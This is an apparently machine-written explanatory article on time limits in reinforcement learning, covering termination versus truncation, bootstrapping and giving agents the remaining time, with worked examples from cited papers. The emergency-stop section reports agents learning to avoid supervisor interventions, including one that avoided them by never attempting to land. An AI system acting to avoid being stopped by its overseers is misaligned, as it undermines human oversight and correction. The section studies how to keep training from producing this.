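# Time limits in reinforcement learning: when to bootstrap, when to show the agent the clock, and what goes wrong

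## Episodes, value estimates and the clock that ends them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The program usually trains in episodes, which are separate attempts at a task. Most episodes have a time limit, a maximum number of steps after which the training software stops the attempt and starts a new one. How the learning rule treats that stop changes what the program learns, because the rule has to estimate the reward that would have come after the last step, and the correct estimate depends on why the attempt stopped.

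### A one-legged robot

A standard practice problem is the Hopper, a simulated robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot that has to hop to the right without falling over. It comes with a widely used library of simulated tasks, the maintained successor to OpenAI's Gym (*Gymnasium*, 2024). The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on (the robot's body, the floor, the physics) is the *environment*. At each step, 125 times per simulated second, the agent receives a description of the current *state*, picks an *action* and gets back a number called the *reward*.

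The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation describes the state with 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. The action is three torques, one per joint. The reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus the robot's forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. A *policy* is the agent's rule for turning states into actions, or into probabilities of actions, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

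An episode begins with the robot standing almost exactly upright; the software randomly shifts each starting position and velocity by at most 0.005. The episode usually ends when the robot falls or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time. A torso height below 0.7 metres or a tilt of more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) counts as a fall. Both endings lead to a *reset*, which puts the robot back at the start. By default, the 11 numbers the agent receives include neither the step count nor the distance covered, so a robot at step 10 and a robot in the same pose at step 999 give the agent the same input.

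### Adding up the rewards

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i}\, R_{t+1+i}$$

Here $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is at least 0 and less than 1, which keeps the endless sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on. A hopper that stands still earns 1 per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ its return over an endless future is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

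If the episode stops at step $T$ and nothing after that counts, the sum is shorter. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

Because the sum has finitely many terms, it stays finite even at $\gamma = 1$, though in practice people often keep $\gamma$ below 1. For the standing hopper at $\gamma = 0.99$, this return depends heavily on the number of steps left, even though the robot's pose and behaviour stay the same. It is just under 100 at the start of a 1,000-step episode, about 63 with 100 steps to go, and 1 with a single step to go.

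The two sums are related by $G_t = G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t} G_T$, where the last term is the tail that the cut removes. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the loss of this tail as a bias in the value estimates. Its blunt remedy is to let episodes run past the nominal limit until the missing tail is too small to matter. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, then $n$ extra steps leave a tail of at most $r_{\max}\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1, this requires 459 extra steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 6,900 for $\gamma = 0.999$. The remedy is therefore practical for smaller $\gamma$, but the number of extra steps grows quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. It also fails if the task cannot run past the limit.

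### Learning one guess from the next

The *value function* of a policy $\pi$ gives the return to expect from each state if the agent follows that policy from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

The agent has to estimate this function from experience. One way is to use Monte Carlo methods, which run each episode to its end, record the return that followed each state, and average the returns for each state. These methods need the episode to finish, but without a time limit, an episode never ends if the policy is good enough never to fall.

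The alternative is to keep a running estimate $V$ and correct it after every step. In deep reinforcement learning $V$ is usually a neural network, and where it guides the policy's updates its name is the *critic*. The correction relies on a simple property of the return, that $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Suppose the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and earns reward $r$. The critic already has an estimate for $s'$, so a better-informed estimate for $s$ is

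$$y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

This is the *one-step target*. The learning rule moves $V(s)$ a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,y - V(s)\,]$$

*Bootstrapping* means using the critic's own estimate of the next state's value in place of rewards not yet observed. Many algorithms use the difference $y - V(s)$ to update the policy as well as the critic. They make an action more probable if the target $y$ is above the critic's estimate $V(s)$ and less probable if it is below, so an error in the target also affects the policy.

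At a true end there is no future to estimate. The usual mathematical device is to imagine that the agent enters a state it can never leave, where every reward is zero. The value of such a state is zero by definition, and the target shrinks to $y = r$. The software has to enforce this, since a neural network will happily output some nonzero number for the pose of a fallen robot. *ReBound* (2026), a paper about learning to drive at speed, shows the usual way of doing so with a switch in the formula:

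$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - c)\max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

$Q$ is a variant of the critic that rates an action in a state, whereas $V$ rates only the state. The variable $c$ is 1 if the car has just crashed and 0 otherwise. A crash sets everything after the first $r$ to zero.

### What the observations leave out

A state has the *Markov property* if, given that state and the current action, knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of the next state and reward. The Hopper's positions and velocities approximate such a state reasonably well when only the physics matters. If a time limit can end the episode, they are no longer enough, because what happens next also depends on the step count.

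A task is *partially observable* if the agent's input omits a relevant part of the state. *State aliasing* occurs when two situations that call for different values or actions produce the same input. The critic must then give both the same value estimate, so what it learns from one situation also changes its estimate for the other.

Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent that can't see the clock can only treat the ending as chance, with odds that depend on its own behaviour. An agent that spends a whole episode in one spot experiences the end from that spot once in $T$ steps, while an agent that always leaves the spot immediately never experiences the end there. The environment therefore appears to change its rules as the policy changes, even though the time limit is fixed.

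### Why set a limit at all

If episodes ended only when the robot fell, a competent hopper could spend the rest of training in one episode, repeating the same steady gait. Pardo and colleagues argue that short stretches of experience are often more efficient, because frequent resets expose the agent to a wider range of situations and make it less likely to settle on a policy that works only in a small region of the state space. The variety a reset adds depends on where it puts the agent. The Hopper's jitter of 0.005 adds very little, and Pardo and colleagues recommend properly randomising the starting states when the interactions are short.

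Time limits also end episodes in which the agent is stuck. This happens easily early in training, when the policy is close to random. A maze agent might keep walking into a wall, for example, or a hopper might fall over in a version of the task with fall detection switched off. Without a limit, such an episode would use computing time indefinitely and teach the agent almost nothing.

A cap on episode length also simplifies bookkeeping. Training programs typically run many copies of the environment side by side and collect a fixed number of steps from each before they update the agent. The cap makes the computation needed for each attempt predictable and lets the data fit into arrays of fixed size. If a batch ends while the robot is in mid-hop, the next batch continues from there without returning the robot to the start. In the stored data, however, the edge of the batch can look like the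 end of an episode. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast graphics-processor code for these calculations, therefore handles the edge of the collection window separately from falls and timeouts, and carries the value of continuing across it.

### One signal, two meanings

An episode can end in a *termination* or a *truncation*. A termination is part of the task, and no further reward is possible after it. A truncation is an interruption from outside the task, after which the agent could have kept earning reward. A time limit causes a termination if the deadline is part of the task, and a truncation otherwise. After a termination the target is $r$, while after a truncation it is $r + \gamma V(s')$, as on any ordinary step. If the software uses a single flag for both, the learning rule has to use the same target for both, which will be wrong in one of the cases.

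The standing hopper shows how large the error can be. Suppose the designer wants a robot that stays up indefinitely and uses the 1,000-step limit only to organise training. The correct value is then 100, and so is the correct target on the last step, $1 + 0.99 \times 100$. If the software treats the timeout as a fall, the target on that step is 1. The critic receives the same 11 numbers on every step, so it has to give every step the same value. With an ordinary target 999 times and a target of 1 once, that value settles where $V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.999 \times V$, at about 91, which is too low for the endless task. If the eight-second deadline were real, 91 would still be too low for most of the episode and far too high at the end. The robot's last action was as good as all the others, but its target is about 90 below the critic's estimate, so the policy update discourages it.

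Popular software used to encourage this mistake. An older version of Gym's Hopper documentation listed the 1,000-step limit alongside the conditions for a fall as reasons the episode "terminates". The Farama Foundation's *Initializing Environments* describes a later revision that replaced the single "done" signal with two, "terminated" and "truncated".

### How the distinction entered the field

The mathematics of real deadlines is much older than this software. Dynamic programming, the classical method for planning when the rules of the environment are known, solves a problem with a fixed end by working backwards. With no steps left the value of every state is zero, and the best value with $h$ steps left follows from the values with $h-1$ steps left:

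$$v_h(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma v_{h-1}(s')\,], \qquad v_0(s) = 0$$

When the problem has a fixed end, every value carries a time index, so step 10 can't be confused with step 999. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience without knowing the rules, developed mostly around the endless version of the problem, and the index was dropped.

Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, returned to finite horizons. He accepted that an ordinary algorithm can solve such a problem if the state includes the time, but considered this inefficient because it ignores what the designer knows about the structure of the environment. Pardo and colleagues credit him with being the first to show in reinforcement learning that the agent needs some notion of time when the task has a deadline. Their setting is broader because they also allow the rewards and the environment's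 behaviour to change with time, which rules out his shortcut of treating many moments at once. A year after Harada, *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon* defined finite-horizon versions of two standard algorithms, Q-learning and R-learning.

Pardo and colleagues argued in 2018 that researchers and the designers of popular benchmarks had still largely overlooked this point. They distinguished two cases. The agent's input should include the time remaining if the agent really has only $T$ steps, but if the limit merely organises training, the learning rule should keep bootstrapping from the last state. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2020) put the time index back into the critic. In *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, they learn a separate value function for each number of steps ahead, and each function bootstraps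 from one with a shorter horizon, as in dynamic programming.

Separating true endings from timeouts has since become routine in principle. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "standard off-policy practice" (off-policy methods can learn from experience collected by an earlier policy). But not all tools handle the distinction by default. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains simulated legged robots, still needs an explicit correction for timeouts because its environment returns the state after the reset by default, but the critic needs the value of the state just before it.

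## Deciding whether the limit belongs to the task

A time limit can look the same in the code whether or not it is part of the task, so the designer has to consider what the agent is for. A useful test is to imagine using the trained agent without the limit. If people would still expect it to do well past the old cutoff, the limit was only a training device, and reaching it is a truncation. If nothing past the cutoff counts, the limit is part of the task, and reaching it is a termination.

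Whether a time limit belongs to the task depends on the intended use, so a limit in the training set-up doesn't settle the question. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* assigns a finite horizon to every environment it uses, although in some of them the horizon is only the point where episodes are cut short. Evaluation rules may not settle it either. *ReBound* trains a small car to keep driving after a crash, but scores the finished policy in runs that end after 500 steps or at the first collision. The stricter rule allows a fair comparison with a controller that does no learning, but it doesn't imply that driving on after a collision is worthless.

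### Three kinds of task

The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, sorts tasks by how they end. A finite-horizon task ends after a fixed number of steps. An indefinite-horizon task must end, but not at a fixed time, for instance when a robot reaches its goal or fails. A continuing task never ends. Running out of time is a termination in a finite-horizon task, and the agent's input should then include the time left. In the other two kinds of task, it is a truncation.

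| Task | Kind | What stopped the episode | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect as many coins as possible in 60 seconds | Finite-horizon | The 60 seconds ran out | Termination, with the time left visible |
| Put a cup on a shelf | Indefinite-horizon | The cup reached the shelf | Termination |
| Put a cup on a shelf | Indefinite-horizon | A 200-step training limit | Truncation |
| Hop forward without falling | Indefinite-horizon | The robot fell | Termination |
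| Hop forward without falling | Indefinite-horizon | A 1,000-step training limit | Truncation |
| Push a cube to one target after another | Continuing | A 50-step training limit | Truncation |

Pardo and colleagues designed the cube task without a terminal state. Whenever the cube touches the target, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the target moves somewhere else. They trained the agent in episodes of 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target, and evaluated it over 1,000 steps.

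In goal-reaching tasks such as the cup, an attempt that runs out of time is easily mistaken for a failed one. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), which estimates from recorded data how good a robot's policy is, describes the resulting error as truncation bias. If the evaluator assumes that a timed-out robot would never have reached the goal, the policy looks worse than it is. In the paper's example, every state of a timed-out episode would receive the most pessimistic value. The paper's method first estimates values from part of the data and then uses them to revise the labels, which raises the estimates for states where the robot was making progress. Some robots that time out really are stuck, however, and the timeout alone isn't enough to distinguish them from slow ones.

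### One clock, three policies

Pardo and colleagues use a small maze, the Two-Goal Gridworld, to show why the classification matters. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the top-right corner and 20 for reaching the bottom-left corner. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying in place gives 0. An episode starts in a random cell and ends at a goal or after three steps. The discount factor is 0.99. The agent explores with random actions and stores a separate value for each action in each cell, so neural network approximation error doesn't affect the result.

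Suppose first that the agent can't see the clock and the learning rule treats a timeout as a real end. From a cell next to the larger goal, stepping in earns $50-1=49$ and ends the episode anyway, so the clock makes no difference. From a cell two moves away, it matters whether the agent is on its first, second or third step. Pardo and colleagues give each case a weight of one third. On the third step the clock stops the episode right after the move, and the target is just the cost, $-1$. On the other two steps the target also includes the discounted value of the next cell. The estimate settles at the average:

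$$v_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}(-1 + 0.99 \times 49) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = -1 + 0.66 \times 49 \approx 31.3$$

Three moves away, the same calculation gives $v_3 = -1 + 0.66 \times 31.34 \approx 19.7$.

If the learning rule bootstraps through the cut, the next cell's value always counts, so the factor is 0.99 instead of 0.66. This gives $-1 + 0.99 \times 49 \approx 47.5$ at two moves and $-1 + 0.99 \times 47.51 \approx 46.0$ at three. A third agent sees the clock and learns a separate value for each number of steps left. The table extends the calculation to five moves and, for simplicity, counts only the larger goal.

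| Moves from the larger goal | Hidden clock treated as an end | Visible clock, with 3 / 2 / 1 steps left | Bootstrapping through the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 / 49 / 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 / 47.5 / 0 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 / 0 / 0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 43.1 |

With the hidden clock, every extra move reduces the estimate by more than a third, so distance matters far more than it should. An agent one move from the smaller goal and five from the larger values the smaller at 19 and the larger at only 6.9, so it goes for the smaller one. With bootstrapping, the smaller goal is still worth 19 but the larger is worth 43.1, so the agent goes for the larger one. It would still prefer the larger goal at distances of up to 23 moves.

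Pardo and colleagues describe the hidden-clock agent as always heading for the closest goal. This generally holds, but when the larger goal is exactly two moves farther away than the smaller one, their formula gives the larger goal a slightly higher value (19.7 against 19, or 12.0 against 11.5).

When the clock is hidden, the agent also learns values for goals it can't reach in time. No three-step episode can take it to a goal five moves away, but the estimate there is still 6.9. Cell five's estimate is based on cell four's, which is based on cell three's, and so on back to the goal. Pardo and colleagues call this leakage. It leads the agent to set off for a goal it can't reach and be penalized for three moves, when staying put would have carried no penalty. Monte Carlo methods don't have this particular problem, because they don't use the estimates of neighbouring cells.

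The agent that sees the clock walks to the closest goal if there is enough time and otherwise stays where it is. Each episode starts with three steps left, so an agent without a clock could do equally well by walking if a goal is within three moves and otherwise staying. But state aliasing harms its learning, because random exploration brings it to the same cell with different amounts of time left.

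The task determines whether to show the agent the clock or to bootstrap. Under a real three-step deadline, the bootstrapping agent would walk away from a goal worth 19 towards one it could not reach. Without a deadline, the visible-clock agent would be wrong to stand still in the middle of the maze. The hidden-clock agent is wrong for both tasks because it chases goals it can't reach in time and settles for the smaller reward when time is unlimited.

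### Two limits at once

A task can have a real deadline and a training cut-off inside it. Suppose the standing hopper, which earns 1 per step, really does have only 1,000 steps, and the designer trains it in pieces of 50. After the first piece there are still 950 steps of reward to come, so the end of the piece is a truncation. Step 1,000 is a termination. If $V(s,h)$ is the value of state $s$ with $h$ steps left, the target after step $k$ of the task is

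$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } k = 1000 \\ r + \gamma V(s', 1000-k) & \text{otherwise, including at the end of a piece} \end{cases}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the remaining value is almost 100 after the first piece, about 39.5 after the nineteenth and 0 after the twentieth. Treating the end of every piece as terminal would set all three values to 0, while ignoring the deadline and bootstrapping after every piece would push them towards 100.

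The clock in the agent's input has to count down to step 1,000, not to the end of the piece. The pieces also have to cover the whole task. If every piece started at step 0, the critic would have to estimate the value of states with 950 steps left without any experience from that part of the task. To avoid this, the designer can let each piece continue where the previous one stopped, or start pieces from varied states with the clock set to match.

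When the real end falls on the last step of a piece, the real end takes precedence, so step 1,000 is a termination. Similarly, *rl-triton* treats a timeout on the last step of a batch as a truncation rather than an ordinary batch edge, because the next stored state would belong to a new episode.

### Leaving the permitted area

Training often stops when a robot crosses a boundary. The Farama Foundation counts this as a truncation if the boundary reflects a physical restriction and is not part of the task. The test for time limits also applies to boundaries. A drone that flies out of range of the laboratory's tracking cameras could have kept flying outdoors, so the stop is a truncation. If the drone must also stay inside a boundary when deployed, crossing it is a failure, which the designer can treat as a termination or penalize.

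If crossing a boundary is treated as truncation, the target depends on the critic's estimate for a state just outside it. Training never continues from that state, so no later experience corrects the estimate, and the critic has to extrapolate from states inside the boundary.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* offers a middle course for limits that an agent can break by degrees. It multiplies both the current reward and the future value by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

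$$y = \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,], \qquad \alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$$

This simplified target omits the terms that regularise the policy. $c$ is the size of the violation, and $\lambda$ sets how severely it counts. Without a violation, $\alpha$ is 1 and the target is the usual one. A violation with $\alpha = 0.5$ would reduce the standing hopper's target from 100 to 50. In one version of the method, the simulator keeps running after a violation, which also gives the critic experience of states beyond the limit. A separate flag still marks real endings.

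The paper applies this method to limits that hold at every moment, such as the force on a simulated walker's joints. The method is less suitable for a budget such as fuel, where the running total matters. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit at every step.

### Collisions that force a reset

A crash can interrupt a task without ending it. In *ReBound*, a one-tenth-scale race car learns on a walled track. When it hits a wall, a fixed controller takes over, backs it away at no more than 1 metre per second and returns control to the learned policy. On one simulated track, recovery took an average of 38 steps, about two seconds.

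The reward already includes a penalty for hitting the wall at speed. Treating the collision as a termination also removes the value of all later driving. The paper calls this extra loss a hidden collision penalty because nobody wrote it into the reward. The error grows as recovery gets faster, because a car that resumes driving sooner has a higher value after the collision.

An ordinary one-step bootstrap from the state after recovery makes the opposite mistake. It gives the car credit for later driving as though recovery took a single step. *ReBound* discounts by the time that actually passed:

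$$y = r + \gamma^{L} \max_{a'} Q(s_{\text{rec}}, a'), \qquad L = 1 + \text{recovery steps}$$

$s_{\text{rec}}$ is the state in which the learned policy regains control. Recovery earns no reward, so a crash lowers the return through the explicit penalty and the delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 38 recovery steps, the target includes about 68% of the value after recovery.

The paper compares these treatments on three simulated tracks, with five training runs each. The returns below are averages over evaluation runs that ended at the first collision or after 500 steps. The last row adds reward centring, which subtracts a learned baseline from every reward to keep the value estimates from becoming large and unstable.

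| How the critic treats a collision | Later value kept | LabTrack-Sim | MoscowRaceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the end of the task | 0% | 52.9 | 136.3 | 161.9 |
| As a one-step interruption | 99% | 11.1 | 84.5 | 52.7 |
| Discounted by recovery time | 68% | 47.4 | 130.6 | 83.9 |
| Discounted by recovery time, with reward centring | 68% | 139.7 | 234.8 | 220.7 |

The one-step treatment had the lowest return on all three tracks, and all its evaluation runs ended in a collision. The critic's estimate left out the time the car would lose recovering, so the car drove too aggressively. But the correct discount alone scored below the end-of-task treatment on every track. The large gains appeared only when the team combined the correct discount with reward centring, and adding reward centring to the end-of-task treatment did not reliably help. The results therefore favour the combination,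 but they don't show that a better target is enough by itself.

Other checks also gave mixed results. With a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), the full method improved the return on two tracks but lowered it from 256.5 to 186.8 on the third. On the real car, when driving continued through recoveries, the full method reached an average return of 68.3, compared with 3.9 for the end-of-task treatment, but each method was trained only once.

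The team also varied the recovery time and measured the fraction of later value that small critics retained. It fell from 0.80 at 30 steps to 0.31 at 640 steps. The fraction should fall as recovery takes longer, but exact discounting would give about 0.74 and 0.002, so the critics greatly overvalued crashes with very long recoveries.

*ReBound* can use the state after the reset in its target because the car will also recover and drive on in actual use. The Hopper would not return to the start after a timeout in actual use, so its target needs the state before the reset. *ReBound* assumes that every collision is recoverable, and a crash that wrecked the car would have to be treated as a termination.

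### An emergency stop

When a supervisor presses an emergency stop, the episode ends but the job usually remains unfinished. By the test, the stop is a truncation, because people would still want the robot to complete its task if there were no supervisor. The stop also indicates that something went wrong, so a designer may be tempted to have the learning rule treat it as a termination. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows what can happen in that case.

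Their supervisor is a simulated expert that stops the episode if the agent's action is worse than the best one by more than a set margin. The agent starts from a prior policy that was trained to imitate the expert but is still far from perfect. Fine-tuning normally adds a reward of $-1$ for each stop and 0 otherwise, and a second term in the objective keeps the agent close to the prior policy.

The test used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land safely. An episode counted as a success if its total reward was at least 200. Training lasted 2.5 million steps, with the policy frozen for the first 200,000 so that the critic could train first. The added reward was set to 0 at every step, even when the supervisor intervened. With nothing new to learn, the agent should have stayed with the prior policy. But when the software marked stops as terminal, the agent learned to avoid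 them and its success rate collapsed. The paper shows the collapse as training curves and gives no final percentage.

Pronovost and colleagues explain that ending the episode removes every reward the agent could have collected later. This loss can outweigh everything else in the objective, including the pull towards the prior policy, so the agent has a strong reason to avoid the stop even though stopping carries no penalty.

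The design also rules out two other reasons fine-tuning can go wrong. The team had chosen the length of the freeze from runs with zero added reward, looking for settings that kept performance stable. They had also found that their way of computing the prior policy's action probabilities could cause a collapse on another task, and corrected this in all their experiments. The evidence still comes from one simulated task with a simulated supervisor.

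Their remedy is to keep bootstrapping. If $e$ is 1 when the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise, the target changes from $-e$ to $-e + \gamma V(s')$. Suppose the next state is worth 50 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The target for an intervention is $-1$ if the stop is marked as terminal and 48.5 if it is marked as truncated. With truncation, the intervention lowers the target by exactly the 1 point that the designer assigned to it.

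The size of that penalty matters because an agent can avoid interventions without doing the task. In other Lunar Lander runs, the supervisor intervened when the craft descended too fast near the ground. A baseline method that learned only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground and never landed.

Truncation corrects the target, but it can't supply the experience that the stop prevented. If a supervisor always intervenes just before a crash, the critic gets no data from crashes, and the explicit penalty has to substitute for it. Unnecessary stops also reduce the data available for learning. Pronovost and colleagues added random false alarms while using truncation. With an 80% chance of a false alarm per episode, the agent still succeeded in 92% of evaluation episodes, compared with 99% without false alarms. At a 99% chance, success fell to 61%, because the agent rarely reached the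 later part of a landing.

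## When the deadline is real: giving the agent the time left

An agent with a real deadline needs to know how much time is left, because the best action in a given situation can depend on it. A delivery robot with ten minutes left can start another round, but with ten seconds left it should stay where it is. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* therefore requires any task with a built-in time limit to include some representation of the remaining time in its observations.

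### A stack of identical problems

Pardo and colleagues describe a task of $T$ steps as a stack of $T$ copies of the same problem. Every copy has the same states and actions, and each action moves the agent on to the next copy. After the last copy there is only the end of the episode. The agent's position in the stack consists of the ordinary state $s$ and the number of steps left, $h = T - t$, and the value function needs both:

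$$v_\pi(s,h) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} R_{t+h} \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The one-step target looks up the next state in the next copy:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends with this step} \\ r + \gamma V(s', h-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With one step left, the target is a reward that the agent observes directly. Correct estimates then spread backwards to states with more steps left, as in dynamic programming. If the agent's input omits $h$, the agent can't tell the copies of a state apart, and the critic has to fit a single number to as many as $T$ different values.

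### Jumping at the last moment

Pardo and colleagues use a two-state task, the Last Moment problem, to show that the best action can also depend on the time left. The agent starts in state A, where waiting gives a reward of 0 and jumping to state B gives a reward of 1. B is a trap with no exit, and every step in it gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after $T$ steps, so the agent should jump on the last one, which earns the reward for jumping and avoids the trap's penalties.

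Working backwards from the deadline gives the values below, without discounting.

| Steps left | Value of B | Waiting in A | Jumping from A | Best action in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Jump |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 | Wait |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 | Wait |

With two steps left, waiting is worth 1 because the agent can still jump on the next step. Jumping now is worth $1 - 1 = 0$ because the agent then spends one step in the trap. An agent that sees the clock earns 1 for any $T$.

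Without the clock, the agent sees only "A" every time it has to choose, so a deterministic rule either always waits and earns 0, or jumps on the first step and earns $1-(T-1) = 2-T$. For $T$ above 1, neither earns more than 0.

A random rule does slightly better at $T=2$. Suppose the agent jumps with probability $p$ whenever it is in A. Jumping on the first step earns 0 in total, while waiting once and then jumping earns 1. The expected return is therefore $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$.

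When $T$ is 3 or more, randomness no longer helps. The agent jumps on the first step with probability $p$, which gives a total return of $-1$ or lower. Only waiting until the last step and then jumping gives a positive return, and the probability of this, $p(1-p)^{T-1}$, is smaller than $p$. The expected return is therefore negative for any $p$ above 0, and the best rule is to always wait. In 2018 Pardo and colleagues gave waiting as the best rule for every $T$ above 1, and corrected the two-step case in a later revision.

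Researchers disagree about how often a random rule beats a deterministic one when situations look alike to the agent. In *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) cite several studies in which random rules won and a newer set of experiments that casts doubt on how general the advantage is. They think the answer depends on what the agent can observe. Their method uses deterministic rules, which are easier to predict, but allows a different rule at each time step, which is enough to earn the full reward in the Last Moment problem.

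### Odds that change with behaviour

To an agent without a clock, the deadline seems random, with a probability of $1/T$ per step in a state it never leaves and zero in a state it always leaves at once. The two-step Last Moment problem shows how this disrupts learning. Suppose the agent jumps with probability $p$ at each step and averages the complete returns that follow each action. Jumping returns 0 on the first step and 1 on the second. Waiting returns an average of $p$ on the first step, because the agent may jump next, and 0 on the second. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average return is $(1-p)/(2-p)$ for jumping and $p/(2-p)$ for waiting.

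| How often the agent jumps from A | Average return after jumping | Average return after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.82 |

Jumping looks far better than waiting when the agent rarely jumps, but worse when it jumps often, even though the rules of the task are the same in all three rows.

Old data can therefore mislead the agent. Many algorithms use *experience replay*, storing past steps in a buffer and learning from them repeatedly. Experience from a time when the agent jumped 10% of the time favours jumping, even if the agent now jumps 90% of the time. For this reason, Pardo and colleagues argue that replay is incompatible with badly handled time limits. If the buffer also stores the number of steps left, the old data remain valid, because a jump with one step left always returns 1.

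### PPO with and without the time left

Pardo and colleagues measured the effect on harder tasks using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together and keeps each policy update small. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that received the remaining time as one extra input, on simulated control tasks from Gym. The number of tasks is 19 in the 2018 proceedings version and 9 in the revised text.

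The limit was 50 steps in Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target, and 1,000 steps in every other task. Both versions treated a timeout as a termination, which is correct when the deadline is real. They used the same published settings and the same 10 random seeds, which fix the random choices in a run. The team repeated the comparison with discount factors of 0.99 and 1.

At 0.99, the two versions often performed about equally at first, and then ordinary PPO stopped improving. Pardo and colleagues give Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and Humanoid, a simulated human body, as examples. They explain that a beginner usually falls long before the deadline. As the agent improves, it reaches the time limit more often, and the critic only then starts to receive conflicting targets for poses that look the same. Hiding the clock can therefore cause no noticeable harm early in training.

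At a discount factor of 1, the difference was much larger, and ordinary PPO often became very unstable. The values learned on InvertedPendulum, where a cart has to keep a pole upright for a reward of 1 per step, help explain why. Without discounting, the value of a balanced pole is the number of steps left, so it falls in a straight line from 1,000 to 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, it follows the same curve as the standing hopper's return, which drops steeply only near the end. PPO with the clock learned both curves accurately, while ordinary PPO learned a flat estimate both times.

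Suppose the flat estimate is the average of the true values over a full episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate is about 90 and is off by more than 10 only during the last 160 steps. With a discount factor of 1, it is about 500 and is off by almost 500 at both the start and the end. These errors make mediocre actions look excellent early in the episode and make the policy update discourage even perfect actions late in the episode, as with the standing hopper.

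An earlier workshop version of the work used 40 seeds on three tasks. Agents that could see the clock did clearly better on Reacher and InvertedPendulum. On the Hopper, with a limit of 300 steps, the results followed the same pattern as in the larger comparison. With a discount factor of 0.99, PPO performed equally well with and without the clock at first. With a discount factor of 1, ordinary PPO was very unstable and learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

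These results strongly support giving the agent the clock when there is no discounting. The support is weaker at the more common discount factor of 0.99, where Pardo and colleagues claim gains on "multiple tasks" rather than all of them. Because they added the clock to the observation, which both the policy and the critic use, their comparison doesn't separate the benefit of more accurate value estimates from the benefit of being able to act differently near the end, as the Hopper does with its final leap.

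### Choosing a clock

The designer can show the agent either the time left or the time elapsed. If the limit never changes, both carry the same information, and the agent could count the steps itself. If the limit varies between episodes, the agent can't work out the time left from the elapsed time alone.

Suppose the Last Moment problem lasts 5 steps in half of the episodes and 10 in the other half. An agent that sees the time left earns 1 in every episode. An agent that sees only the elapsed time doesn't know on step 5 whether to jump. Jumping earns 1 if the limit is 5 and −4 if it is 10, an average of −1.5. Waiting until step 10 is better, because it earns 0 in the short episodes and 1 in the long ones, an average of 0.5. Pardo and colleagues chose the remaining time because it also works when limits vary.

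The clock also needs a scale that suits a neural network. Pardo and colleagues ran it from 1 down to 0 in the workshop version of their paper and between −1 and 1 later. Either range is fine for a fixed limit. When limits vary, a fraction of the episode's own limit is ambiguous, because "half the time left" can mean 25 steps or 500. Dividing the steps left by the same maximum in every episode avoids this. The designer also has to vary the limit during training, because an agent trained only on 1,000-step episodes must extrapolate if it is given 2,000 steps.

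Scaling the time left can make the last few steps hard to distinguish. On a range from −1 to 1, one step of a 1,000-step episode changes the input by only 0.002. A network that responds smoothly to its inputs may have trouble reversing its choice over such a small change, as the Last Moment problem requires. Adding a second input that changes only near the deadline, or giving the network the logarithm of the steps left, would make the inputs for the final steps differ more.

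A robot's steps may also take unequal amounts of time. If the deadline is in seconds, a step counter would be misleading, so Pardo and colleagues suggest using the real clock.

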